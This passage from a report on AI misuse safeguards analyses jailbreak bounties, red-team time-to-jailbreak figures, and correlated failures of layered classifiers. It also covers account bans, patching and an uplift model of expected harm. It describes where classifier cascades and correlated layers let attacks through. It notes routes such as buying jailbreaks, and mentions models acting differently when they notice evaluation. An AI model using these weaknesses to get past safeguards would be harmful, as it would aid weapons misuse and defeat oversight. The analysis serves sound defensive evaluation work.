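Anthropic next opened a demonstration version to the public, from 3 to 10 February 2025 according to The Decoder (2025). Participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader gave them feedback. Anthropic reports that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and that four of them did so on all eight. It estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Participants could use different methods for different questions, and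 Anthropic later counted one universal jailbreak from the bounty, meaning a single method that worked on all eight.

Even people who had nearly finished progressed slowly. Those who had answered seven questions needed at least three more hours of active work to answer the last one, and the sixth question took at least 40 rounds of feedback. These details suggest a curve that climbs in steps. However, the average of 50 hours covers only the people who succeeded. A full distribution would also include the other 335, each with an evasion cost higher than the hours they spent before stopping.

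The answers also tended to be less detailed than an unprotected model's. On seven of the eight questions, the average passing answer earned between 59% and 75% of the unprotected model's points. On the eighth, it scored slightly higher than the unprotected model, with 4.8 points against 4.4. Participants moved on as soon as they passed, so the same methods might have produced better answers with more work.

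Anthropic cited these exercises in May 2025 as evidence for the protections on Claude Opus 4, although the classifiers had changed. The new ones were smaller and had a lower target for false refusals, and Anthropic acknowledged that they might be less robust. To compare the old and new classifiers, the company replayed attacks from an earlier bounty. The old system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, blocked 93.1% of them, and the release candidate blocked 98.3%. The candidate also blocked 99.7% of 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions.

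The replay is reasonable evidence that the new classifiers had not become weaker against old attacks. But nobody had designed those attacks to defeat the new classifiers, so the percentages do not measure how long a person would need to find a new attack that works. The two measures can differ widely. For example, the older system let through about 7% of the stored attacks, although no red-teamer had found a universal jailbreak of it. Live testing of the newer defences found several jailbreaks. Most produced much poorer answers than an unprotected system would give, and Anthropic found fixes for them.

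*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems under broadly similar rules. The red team again had eight questions, this time about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as "high-risk" if it got a system to answer more than five of the questions and score at least half the unprotected model's marks on them. The universal jailbreaks in the table got answers to all eight.

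| System | High-risk finds | Queries sent | Finds per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks found in the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | None |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | None in over 1,700 hours |

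The final version also flagged only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so its strength did not come from refusing more. The evidence that it is harder to break is weaker than it looks in the table. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk finds on average. If finds are independent, that rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. The rate per query can also fall without any improvement in security, because a red-teamer who automates hopeless queries lowers it with no extra effort.

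Whether the final version has a known universal jailbreak depends on the definition. A footnote in the paper defines a universal jailbreak as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of target queries. The single high-risk jailbreak found got answers to more than five of eight queries, so it appears to meet that definition but not the stricter standard used for the headline result.

### Hours and dollars in outside tests

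The AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers almost as accurate as those of a similar unprotected model. For biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas, this took 10 minutes on one system and over seven hours on another. The expert in the shorter test could use a publicly known weakness, while the longer test required a new jailbreak. The difference is roughly fortyfold, but each system was tested only once, which provides little evidence of how much experts vary.

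In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies says his team needed about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and about 10 minutes to break its safeguards in other harmful categories. A single figure for the model would not show this difference. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Davies calls time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones.

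More capable models are not necessarily harder to break. In a public competition that the AI Security Institute helped run, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness. The institute attributes stronger safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them.

Evasion cost can also be measured in money. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' example has up to $30,000, so the price of jailbreaking either of the first two models would not be much of an obstacle.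 However, money spent on computing or subscriptions does not convert directly into hours of a novice's time.

### When a red team finds nothing

Thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak sound reassuring, and a short calculation shows how much they establish. Assume that red-teamers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that each find is independent of the others. The chance of finding none in T hours is then

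P(no finds) = e^(−λT).

The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is roughly 3 divided by T. For 3,000 hours, the bound is one find per 1,000 hours. The estimate of 4,720 hours lowers it to about one per 1,570 hours, and the 1,700 hours spent on the final version of the 2026 system give about one per 570 hours.

If 100,000 people each spend three hours looking for universal jailbreaks after release, the public will have spent 300,000 hours in total. At the upper bound of one find per 1,000 hours, they would find 300. The true rate may be much lower, but even one find per 30,000 hours would produce ten. At that rate, a red team would have a 90% chance of finding nothing in 3,000 hours. One jailbreak may be enough for an attacker if the person who finds it publishes it.

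Longer red-teaming cannot close this gap. To be 95% confident that the public has at least a 95% chance of finding nothing in 300,000 hours, a developer would need to red-team for about 17.5 million hours without finding anything.

Assuming a constant rate is convenient but unrealistic. An hour of effort from a curious member of the public probably yields fewer finds than an hour from a paid specialist. People also share partial successes, which would make finds more frequent over time. The developer's fixes lower the rate again.

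Each participant's early hours may also add very little to the test. A total of 3,000 hours averages about 16 for each of the 183 participants, and 4,720 hours averages about 26. In the later public challenge, nobody answered all eight questions in less than an estimated 33 hours. The questions and classifiers were different, and some of the 183 must have worked far longer than the average. Even so, many probably stopped before they had a realistic chance of succeeding. Thirty people working 100 hours each would have been a harder test than 300 people working ten hours each, although both total 3,000 hours.

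### What makes the estimate conservative

The published results cast doubt on most of the premises that Clymer and colleagues use to argue that a novice would need at least as many hours as the red team.

The requests must represent what an attacker would ask, which is hard to ensure because safeguards block some requests much more reliably than others. The AI Security Institute has found models that answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak, even within a category that was otherwise defended. If an attacker would use such requests to cause harm, an average over the whole set will overstate the evasion cost.

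Testing with safer substitute questions adds uncertainty because the result depends strongly on which questions are chosen. Anthropic's release candidate blocked 64.6% of the prompts or answers from one public set of hazardous-knowledge questions, 72.3% from a virology test, and 100% from the company's own trial of planning an attack. The public sets leave out the most dangerous material, so the lower figures don't necessarily indicate a weakness. A substitute question gives a conservative estimate only if the safeguards work no better on it than on the real question.

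The safeguards in the test must also be no stronger than those in deployment. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the two differ only in how often the developer patches, and experts judge that this difference does not favour the developer. Larger differences can easily arise, as two of Anthropic's tests show. A prototype that refused many harmless requests went over 3,000 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak. When the company later tested classifiers of the same general design, set to refuse about 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks after an average of 27 hours. Using the first result for the second system would have greatly overstated the effort needed to evade it, although the change in settings may not explain the whole difference, because attackers had gained experience in the meantime.

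Red team members must be more skilled than novices, equally well equipped, and properly motivated. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, pay them a wage plus a bonus for success, and drop those who do much worse than the rest. They would exclude anyone who owns shares in the developer, because shareholders gain when the model is released. Anthropic's 2025 bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000, and the company calculated that the top payment equals $520 an hour if a jailbreak takes 50 hours. That rate assumes success, and if participants spend a combined 1,000 hours for each jailbreak found, the same payment averages $26 an hour, which may be too little to keep specialists involved.

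Anthropic's two-stage system directly tests this premise. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak of it, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty did not capture the best available skill. Its participants may still have been better than any novice working alone, and the grader told them when an answer was right, which a novice would not know. But a novice can also use an expert's work, so Clymer and colleagues let the red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. That helps mainly after release, since few outsiders can have published a jailbreak of a system they could not yet use.

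Letting red-teamers choose the order of requests is meant to make the estimate cautious. They can begin with the easiest, whereas a real attacker needs answers in roughly the order of the work. At any given hour, the red team should therefore have fulfilled at least as many requests as an attacker of equal skill. But the estimate can be too high if the developer extends the curve beyond the requests tested. Suppose a set has ten requests that take one hour each and ten that take ten hours each. A red-teamer who starts with the easy ones finishes all 20 after 110 hours, and by the end is fulfilling one request every ten hours. Extending the curve at that pace to 40 requests gives 310 hours. A set of 40 with the same mix would take only 220 hours, because half of the 20 added requests would be easy, so the extended curve would overstate the evasion cost by about 40%.

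Clymer and colleagues offer alternatives for developers who want a more realistic test. Developers can give out the requests in the order an attacker would need them, and start red-teamers at different points so that the test covers the whole set. They can also score each red-teamer by the category in which they fulfilled the fewest requests, which removes the reward for fulfilling only the easy ones. Assigning requests in random order is simpler, but could make the safeguards look weaker or stronger than they are against a real attacker.

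The last premise is that the model behaves in the test as it will in use. If a model recognised a red-team exercise and refused more firmly than usual, the measured hours would be too high. Clymer and colleagues consider this unlikely because a model would need hidden goals compatible with helping novices cause large-scale harm, and current models do not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. They also see no plausible party that would tamper with the training data to help novices.

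That reasoning is plausible for deliberate deception, but a model could behave differently under test without intending to deceive. When the AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests, it found no model reasoning openly about underperforming on purpose, but in a few cases models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently. Those records came from tests of what models can do, so they do not show that red-team hours are inflated. A developer could check by mixing red-team requests into traffic that resembles ordinary use and comparing the refusal rates.

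## Combining the results of separate safeguards

The hours a red team spends measure only the safeguards that the developer left running during the test. The developer usually also has results in other units, such as the share of harmful requests a classifier misses or the time a banned user needs to get a new account. The developer can multiply the probabilities that each safeguard fails when each has its own chance to stop the same request. When an attacker must get past the safeguards one after another, the developer can instead add up the time each one takes to get past.

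### Multiplying failure probabilities

In layer of protection analysis, process engineers estimate how often an initiating event happens, such as a cooling valve sticking. They multiply that frequency by the probability that each layer of protection fails when needed. According to Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), the result is a "mitigated event frequency", which engineers compare with a target. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) adds that they estimate how severe the consequences would be and follow conservative rules when combining the numbers. The method has spread since the institute's process safety centre published a textbook on it in 2001.

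Suppose a valve sticks once every ten years, the operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and a relief valve fails one time in a hundred. The accident then happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. If the target is once in 100,000 years, the plant needs another layer that fails no more than one time in ten.

AI developers rely on the same reasoning when they appeal to defence in depth, which means having several protections so that one can fail without disaster. OpenAI cites this principle as the basis for its Safeguards Reports. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the principle is a claim about arithmetic: if the layers fail independently, the probability that an attack succeeds is the product of their miss rates. According to the book, "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

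How much protection separate safeguards provide together depends largely on whether their failures are independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if they are perfectly correlated. With perfect correlation, nine of the techniques add no protection.

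### When a safeguard counts as an independent layer

Engineers don't give credit for every safeguard in a plant. The Health and Safety Laboratory lists three conditions:

- Independence. The layer must not depend on the other layers or on the initiating event.
- Effectiveness. The layer must be able to prevent the unsafe state without help from any other measure. It must therefore detect the problem, decide what to do and act.
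- Auditability. The operator must be able to demonstrate all this with documented evidence.

The process-safety firm Primatech warns that people often misapply these conditions, and that a safeguard may count as an independent layer in one scenario but not in another. For example, an alarm that runs on mains electricity protects against a stuck valve but fails if the accident begins with a power cut.

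Account bans fail the effectiveness condition if the enforcement team learns about suspicious users only from the classifiers' logs. The team can decide to ban a user and carry out the ban, but it can't detect misuse independently, so a request that gets past the classifiers gets past the ban system too. Offline monitoring with different classifiers would give the team a separate source of information, though those classifiers might also miss the request.

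The initiating event, a dangerous request, poses a more basic difficulty. Attackers choose requests that seem likely to get through, so the frequency of dangerous requests and the failure rate of the safeguards depend on each other.

Some arrangements that look like two layers give only one chance to block a request. In the two-stage system that Anthropic adopted for its newer classifiers, a first stage that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends only those it flags to a more powerful second stage. The second stage never receives the exchanges that the first misses. *Agentic Security* (2026) explains that the detection rates in such a cascade multiply, because both stages must flag an exchange. If each stage catches 95% of the harmful exchanges that reach it, the cascade catches about 90% and misses almost 10%. Two independent classifiers with the same detection rate, each able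 to block on its own, would miss only 0.25%.

Developers accept this because the stages' false alarm rates multiply as well. If the first stage flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those, users see refusals on only 0.05% of harmless exchanges. The cascade also saves a lot of compute. Anthropic's single classifier for whole exchanges used 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced, while the final cascade adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

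The cascade includes an external classifier that reads the text and a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Anthropic describes the two as complementary, since each detects things the other misses. But combining them in the second stage doesn't catch an exchange that the first stage let through.

A third arrangement requires averaging the safeguards' error rates. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a 2026 paper on Google's models, describes a cascade in which a probe decides most cases and defers about 8% to a larger model. Each case gets only one final decision, so the overall error rate is roughly the average of the two models' error rates, weighted by the share of cases each decides. If the probe is wrong on 4% of the cases it decides and the larger model on 1% of those it receives, the overall error rate is about 3.8%.

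### Why classifiers miss the same requests

Even when two classifiers can each block a request and neither uses the other's output, their misses may not be independent. A related problem arises in software engineering, where some engineers tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proved that versions written independently may not fail independently, as the engineers had hoped they would.

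Eckhardt and Lee write θ(x) for the proportion of all the programs that might have been written that would fail on input x. If inputs arrive at random, one randomly chosen program fails with a probability equal to the average of θ(x). Two fail on the same input with a probability equal to the average of θ(x) squared. In symbols, with E for the average over inputs and Var for the variance:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

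Multiplying the two failure rates gives (E[θ])², which leaves out the variance of θ. That variance is zero only if all inputs, apart from those that practically never occur, are equally difficult. Otherwise, two programs fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, even if the teams wrote them without communicating.

The same reasoning applies to two classifiers if θ(x) is the chance that a classifier misses request x. Suppose that 90% of harmful requests are easy to recognise and 10% are hard, and that the two classifiers have the same miss rate as each other on each kind.

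| Kind of request | Share of requests | One classifier misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard | 10% | 91% | 82.8% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 8.3% |

Multiplying the two average miss rates gives a 1% chance that a request gets past both classifiers. The actual figure is 8.3%, so the second classifier catches only about a sixth of the requests the first one misses. Adding more classifiers of the same kind lowers this figure slowly. With ten, 3.9% of requests would still get past all of them, compared with one in ten billion if the classifiers were independent.

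These figures still assume that the attacker sends easy and hard requests in the same proportions as the test set. An attacker who sends only hard requests gets past both classifiers 83% of the time. A jailbreak has the same effect because it rewords an easy request so that the classifiers no longer detect it. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, which is reasonable for an autopilot but not for misuse.

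Variation in difficulty can also help the developer if the classifiers find different requests difficult. Suppose the second classifier misses 11% of the easy requests but only 1% of the hard ones. Its average miss rate is still 10%, but only 0.19% of requests now get past both classifiers, less than if their misses were independent. Pairs of classifiers with the same average miss rates can therefore differ more than fortyfold in the share of requests that get past both, and testing each classifier alone will not reveal this difference.

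In experiments with human programmers, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to similarly trained people making similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem, and argues that the problem is even worse for components built from the same AI model. It cites a study of programs written by twelve language models, in which a majority vote among five gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent failures would have given.

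### Common causes and the beta factor

Two safeguards can also fail together because of a single event. At Anthropic, for instance, one switch can disable both blocking and logging. Reliability engineers often allow for such common causes with a beta factor, written β, which is the fraction of a layer's failures that also take out the others. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, calls it the standard treatment of common-cause failure. For two layers that each fail with probability p, a simple version of the calculation is:

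P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The first term covers failures from the common cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If each layer fails 1% of the time and β is 10%, the first term is 0.1% and the second is about 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% that multiplication alone would give. A third layer exposed to the same common cause would reduce only the second term, so the total would stay just above 0.1%.

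AI developers have few records from which to estimate β, and attackers have reason to look for the common cause. A published jailbreak that defeats refusal training and both classifiers makes β effectively 1 for everyone who uses it, whatever its value was in testing. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one number could describe how programs fail together, because the chance of a joint failure varies with the input.

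### Measured dependence between AI safeguards

Yang measured how often safeguards for AI agents miss the same dangerous actions, such as deleting a company's database. The test set had 1,119 actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Yang also converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers. Two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, and the rules plus one judge to between 1.8 and 2.1.

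A safeguard's score when tested alone was a poor guide to what it added to the others. An extra pack of rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that three judges together had missed. Both rates count a referral to a human reviewer as a miss. One judge referred so many cases that its miss rate was 1.4% with referrals counted as catches and 9.8% with them counted as misses. A developer that counts referrals as catches must therefore show that someone reviews them in time.

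Yang did not establish that the rules and the judges were independent. The rate at which both missed an action almost exactly matched the product of their separate miss rates, but that result rests on seven joint misses, and no attacker adapted to the safeguards. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in an area they hadn't been written for, and a layer that misses that many adds little protection even if its failures are independent.

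There is only weak evidence that buying the second classifier from another company reduces shared misses. When Yang added a judge from a different vendor with well-documented results, its misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as those judges' misses overlapped with one another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites similar evidence from other tasks, where models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance.

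*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) studies jailbreak safeguards against an adaptive attacker and distinguishes three tests that researchers often confuse. Attacking each safeguard separately shows whether the same harmful topics can get past both, but the successful prompts may be different. Sending the same prompt to both safeguards measures their joint miss rate on that input, which researchers try to predict by multiplying the separate miss rates. Attacking the assembled system measures what a real attacker faces, and neither of the other tests can replace it.

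For two safeguards that see the same prompts and miss shares p₁ and p₂ of them, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the joint miss rate as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. In the earlier example, with two classifiers that each miss 10% and jointly miss 8.3%, ρ is 0.81. The formula is exact, but ρ has to come from a test on shared prompts like those an attacker would send.

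One study tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected open model. Without safeguards, adaptive attacks succeeded on 74% of 100 harmful topics. A guard model, which classifies both prompts and answers, cut this rate to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference, and the sixth reduced the rate to 65%. A different kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the guard model 19% of the time.

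The guard model provided so much of the protection that the researchers also tested the other six safeguards without it. When they attacked each safeguard separately, 47% of the topics got past all six, compared with 57% when they attacked the six as one system. The best single safeguard let through 65%, so combining them helped, but less than half as much as the separate results suggested. The researchers also tested four pairs, and each pair let through at least as many topics as its stronger safeguard did alone.

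Combining the safeguards also led to more refusals of harmless requests than expected. All seven together refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that none of them had refused on its own. Some safeguards alter the prompt or the model's instructions, which changes what the next safeguard receives.

Vicuna-7B is an old model, and most of the safeguards were far weaker than a major developer's, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over. The experiment is still a reason not to add up results from separate tests. It also supports Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. After Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how readily the unprotected model answered each topic, 71% of the correlation between the weaker safeguards disappeared. On a more strongly protected model, 34% did. Yang's estimates of the same effect for judges range from 32% to 62%. Difficulty therefore explains some of the dependence,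 but nobody can yet say how much.

A developer who has not tested how often safeguards fail together can still put an upper limit on their joint miss rate. If each layer can block a request independently and none alters what the others see, the layers together miss no more of a given set of requests than the best layer misses alone. For two classifiers that each miss 10% of the same test requests, the developer can therefore claim only that they jointly miss at most 10%. This limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Researchers have published attacks that defeat layered safeguards by working on one layer at a time, so a low joint miss rate on fixed requests is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a patient attacker.

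Clymer and colleagues test most of their safeguards together. In the main evaluation, the red team faces refusal training and both classifiers at once, so the evasion curve already reflects any weakness these safeguards share. The developer therefore doesn't need to know each safeguard's miss rate or assume that the safeguards fail independently.

### Adding the time that bans cost

Account bans are harder to include in the same test. If the developer kept banning red-teamers, they would spend much of their time opening new accounts rather than looking for jailbreaks, and the results would vary more. Clymer and colleagues therefore let red-teamers keep their accounts during the main evaluation. The system tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time.

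A separate ban evaluation determines the size of the penalty. Another red team tries to get past the identity checks and open new accounts, and the developer measures how long this takes. Experts then adjust the figure for methods that would be illegal for the red team to try. The developer needs to run this evaluation only once for a given set of identity checks and may be able to use existing studies.

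The total time needed to evade the safeguards is the time spent getting requests answered plus the number of bans multiplied by the time needed to replace an account. Suppose a red-teamer spends 20 hours getting a set of requests answered and would have received four bans. If replacing each account takes 6 hours, the total is 20 + 4 × 6 = 44 hours.

Red-teamers need to know the penalty for bans before they start, because it affects which strategy is best. Suppose a more careful colleague takes 32 hours but receives only one ban. This looks worse than 20 hours, but once the penalties are added, the careful red-teamer's total of 38 hours is the lower one. A team that believed bans carried no penalty would have no reason to look for this strategy, and the developer would overestimate the effort that evasion requires.

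Premise C2.2.2 covers this part of the argument. In Clymer and colleagues' summary, the premise is that the separate evaluations of components such as bans and patching are conservative. In the full claim tree, it covers only the delay that bans cause, and the evidence is that the ban team is competent and properly motivated and that experts have allowed for illegal methods.

That evidence supports the 6 hours but not the four bans, which come from the main evaluation. The simulated system must therefore issue bans no faster than the real one. If a human reviewer in deployment takes three days to confirm each ban, an attacker can keep using the account for those three days. A simulation that bans people immediately would count delays that real attackers don't face.

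### Testing patches separately

A red-team test can make patching look useless because red-teamers can work through their requests faster than a real attacker would. The developer in the example patches every 24 hours. A novice building a weapon can use only a few answers a day, because they spend the rest of the time on other work. A red-teamer has no other work and could use a universal jailbreak to get the whole set of requests answered before the next update.

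Clymer and colleagues correct for this by patching after 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. They take three to be the most requests that a novice could use in a day. If a set has 30 requests and every patch works, a red-teamer needs ten different jailbreaks to finish it. If a patch fails, the same jailbreak continues to work.

Red-teamers may find too few jailbreaks for the main evaluation to show much about patching. In that case, the developer can test patching separately by making several edited versions of a known jailbreak and giving each to a different red team member. Each version is a hypothetical case that shows how long a jailbreak of that kind remains useful once the developer starts patching, so one jailbreak provides several observations.

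Results from twenty versions of the same jailbreak are less informative than their number suggests. A patch that blocks one version may well block the rest, yet fail against a jailbreak that works differently. The developer would need results from several unrelated jailbreaks to learn how reliably it can patch jailbreaks in general, rather than just that one method.

The developer must also avoid using information in the test that it wouldn't have after release. Red-teamers submit successful answers to a grader, so the developer can see at once that a jailbreak works. In deployment, it can patch only the jailbreaks that the output classifier flags, someone posts online or a participant reports for a bounty. If the developer patches every jailbreak that reaches the grader, the test will overstate how quickly the developer can stop an attacker who avoids detection and tells nobody.

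### Shortcuts and overlapping controls

Adding up the hours is valid only if the attacker must do every part of the work. A novice in the example has up to $30,000 and may prefer to buy something that would take days to make. The table continues the calculation for three routes, using invented times.

| Route | Hours getting requests answered | Hours replacing accounts | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
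| Find a jailbreak and open four new accounts | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| Find a jailbreak and buy four accounts | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Buy a jailbreak that triggers no bans | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The fastest available route sets the evasion time, so the estimate for this attacker should be 3 hours. Making it harder to open an account would raise only the first of the three totals. The red team can buy jailbreaks too, so its results can reflect the third route. But buying someone else's verified account may be illegal, so the red team can't test that route. Experts have to estimate how long it would take, even though it may be the easiest route.

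Waiting time can also distort the total. If an identity check takes 6 hours but needs only 10 minutes of the attacker's attention, the attacker can spend the rest of the time on other work or prepare several accounts in advance. A developer that adds those 6 hours to 20 hours of active work treats overlapping time as sequential. It should count either active effort throughout or elapsed time throughout, and let the ban team open accounts before they need them.

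The controls also overlap. One suspicious request can lead the classifier to block the answer and log the incident, which then counts towards a ban and supplies an example for the next patch. An attacker whom the classifier catches may therefore lose both the account and the jailbreak. Counting only the loss of the account would underestimate the attacker's effort, which is acceptable in a conservative estimate. Adding the effort of finding a new jailbreak could count the same work twice if patching was active in the main evaluation and the recorded hours already include that search.

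When the classifier misses a request, nothing blocks or logs it, no ban follows, and the developer has no example to patch unless another source supplies one. If a red-teamer gets all the requests answered in 20 hours without triggering a flag, their evasion time is 20 hours, even if the average red-teamer spends another 24 replacing accounts. The developer should add the time penalty for bans to each person's curve according to the bans that person received. Adding an average penalty to everyone would hide the attackers against whom bans give no protection.

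## Uplift and the calculation of expected harm

Suppose a developer finds that its safeguards would delay a novice by 30 days. Whether that is enough depends on how long the rest of the attack takes, how many people would attempt it and how many of them would give up during the delay. Clymer and colleagues combine these quantities in an "uplift model", which converts the effort needed to evade safeguards into expected harm per year. The AI Security Institute presents the model as one possible way to use test results in a release decision. A web version lets readers enter their own figures.

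### The equations

The model measures the difficulty of a successful attack by the time it takes. An unprotected assistant shortens that time, and safeguards lengthen it again. An effort counts as an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts expected per year | Threat experts |
| D | Damage expected from one successful attempt | Threat experts |
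| T | Time a person invests in an attempt, which varies between people; f(t) is its probability density | Threat experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t if the assistant is not available | Threat experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the unprotected assistant | Experts, using tests of the model's dangerous capabilities |
| Q | Harmful requests a novice makes per day to the unprotected assistant | Experts, using the same tests |
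| E(r) | Time spent evading safeguards to have r requests fulfilled | Red team |
| p_post(t) | Chance of success after time t with the safeguarded assistant | Calculated from the three rows above |

In this section, T means only time. In the claim tree, it stood for the risk threshold. Clymer and colleagues use the letter for both.

The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where the integral runs over all possible lengths of time. For each length, it multiplies the chance of success by the share of attempts that last that long, then adds up the results. This gives the average chance of success per attempt. Multiplying by a gives the expected number of successes per year, and multiplying by D gives the harm. The developer calculates R(none) with the curve p_none and R(post) with the curve p_post. Uplift is the difference:

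U = R(post) − R(none).

The developer can't observe p_post before release, so it derives the curve from p_pre:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

A novice making Q requests per day needs r/Q days to get r requests answered by the unprotected assistant. Getting as many answered by the safeguarded assistant takes an extra E(r) days. The safeguarded curve is therefore the unprotected curve shifted to the right, and the shift grows as the attacker needs more answers.

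The printed formula for R(none) mistakenly uses the curve for the unprotected assistant. The definitions require p_none, which appears nowhere in the printed equations. A developer who used the formula as printed would subtract the harm expected with an unprotected assistant instead of the harm expected without any assistant. Any model whose safeguards slowed attackers even slightly would then have a negative uplift and pass.

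### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that novices make ten attempts per year and each success causes 1,000 units of harm. An attempt has a 2% chance of success once the attacker has spent enough time on it, and no chance before then. The attacker needs 180 days without AI, but only 60 days with the unprotected assistant, making one request per day. The time people spend on an attempt follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, so the share of attempts lasting at least s days is e^(−s/60).

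If an attacker needs s days, the formula for expected harm becomes

R = 10 × 1,000 × 0.02 × e^(−s/60) = 200 × e^(−s/60).

Now suppose that getting past the safeguards takes half a day per request. The 60 requests then add 30 days, so the attacker needs 90 days in total.

| Situation | Days needed | Attempts that last long enough | Expected harm per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 180 | 5.0% | 10.0 | |
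| Unprotected assistant | 60 | 36.8% | 73.6 | 63.6 |
| Half a day of evasion per request | 90 | 22.3% | 44.6 | 34.7 |
| Two days of evasion per request | 180 | 5.0% | 10.0 | 0 |

(Some differences in this section appear to be off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

If evading the safeguards takes half a day per request, the safeguards remove a little under half of the uplift. The remaining 44.6 units correspond to one successful attack about every 22 years. If evasion takes two days per request, it uses up all 120 days the assistant would have saved, and the uplift disappears even though every request can still get through.

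Above two days per request, the equation is misleading because it does not account for the fact that an attacker could stop using an assistant that slowed the work down. At three days per request, the attacker would need 240 days and the expected harm would fall to 3.7 units, as if releasing the assistant made the world safer. A careful developer would therefore never let p_post fall below p_none.

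A delay of half a day per request is plausible only if jailbreaks stop working quickly. In tests of one of Anthropic's earlier systems, red-teamers found universal jailbreaks after 27 hours on average. An equally skilled attacker searching eight hours a day would need about 3.4 days. If the jailbreak then works for all 60 requests, the attacker needs 63.4 days and the uplift is 59.6, only 6% less than with no safeguards. If a patch disables each jailbreak after seven requests, the attacker needs nine jailbreaks. Finding them takes about 30 days and reduces the uplift to around 34, so most of the protection in this example comes from making the attacker repeat the search.

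### How long attackers persist

The estimate is sensitive to T, the average time that people invest, which no red team can measure. The next table varies only T and keeps the same safeguards, at half a day per request.

| Average time invested | Harm without the assistant | Uplift, unprotected | Uplift, safeguarded | Share of uplift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.5 | 26.6 | 9.5 | 64% |
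| 60 days | 10.0 | 63.6 | 34.7 | 46% |
| 120 days | 44.6 | 76.7 | 49.8 | 35% |

Given the same red-team results, a developer with a limit of 20 units of uplift would release the model if it believed attackers invest 30 days on average, and withhold it if it believed they invest 60. Delays deter impatient attackers most, so the same safeguards remove a smaller share of the uplift when attackers are more persistent.

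Expected harm also depends on how much evasion time varies between attackers. Suppose half the attackers get a working jailbreak from someone else and lose no time, while the other half lose 60 days. The average is still 30 days, but the expected harm is 50.3 units instead of 44.6, and the uplift is 40.4 instead of 34.7. The developer should therefore calculate the harm for each evasion time and then average the results. Averaging the times first would miss much of the harm from attackers who evade the safeguards easily.

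### Total risk and added risk

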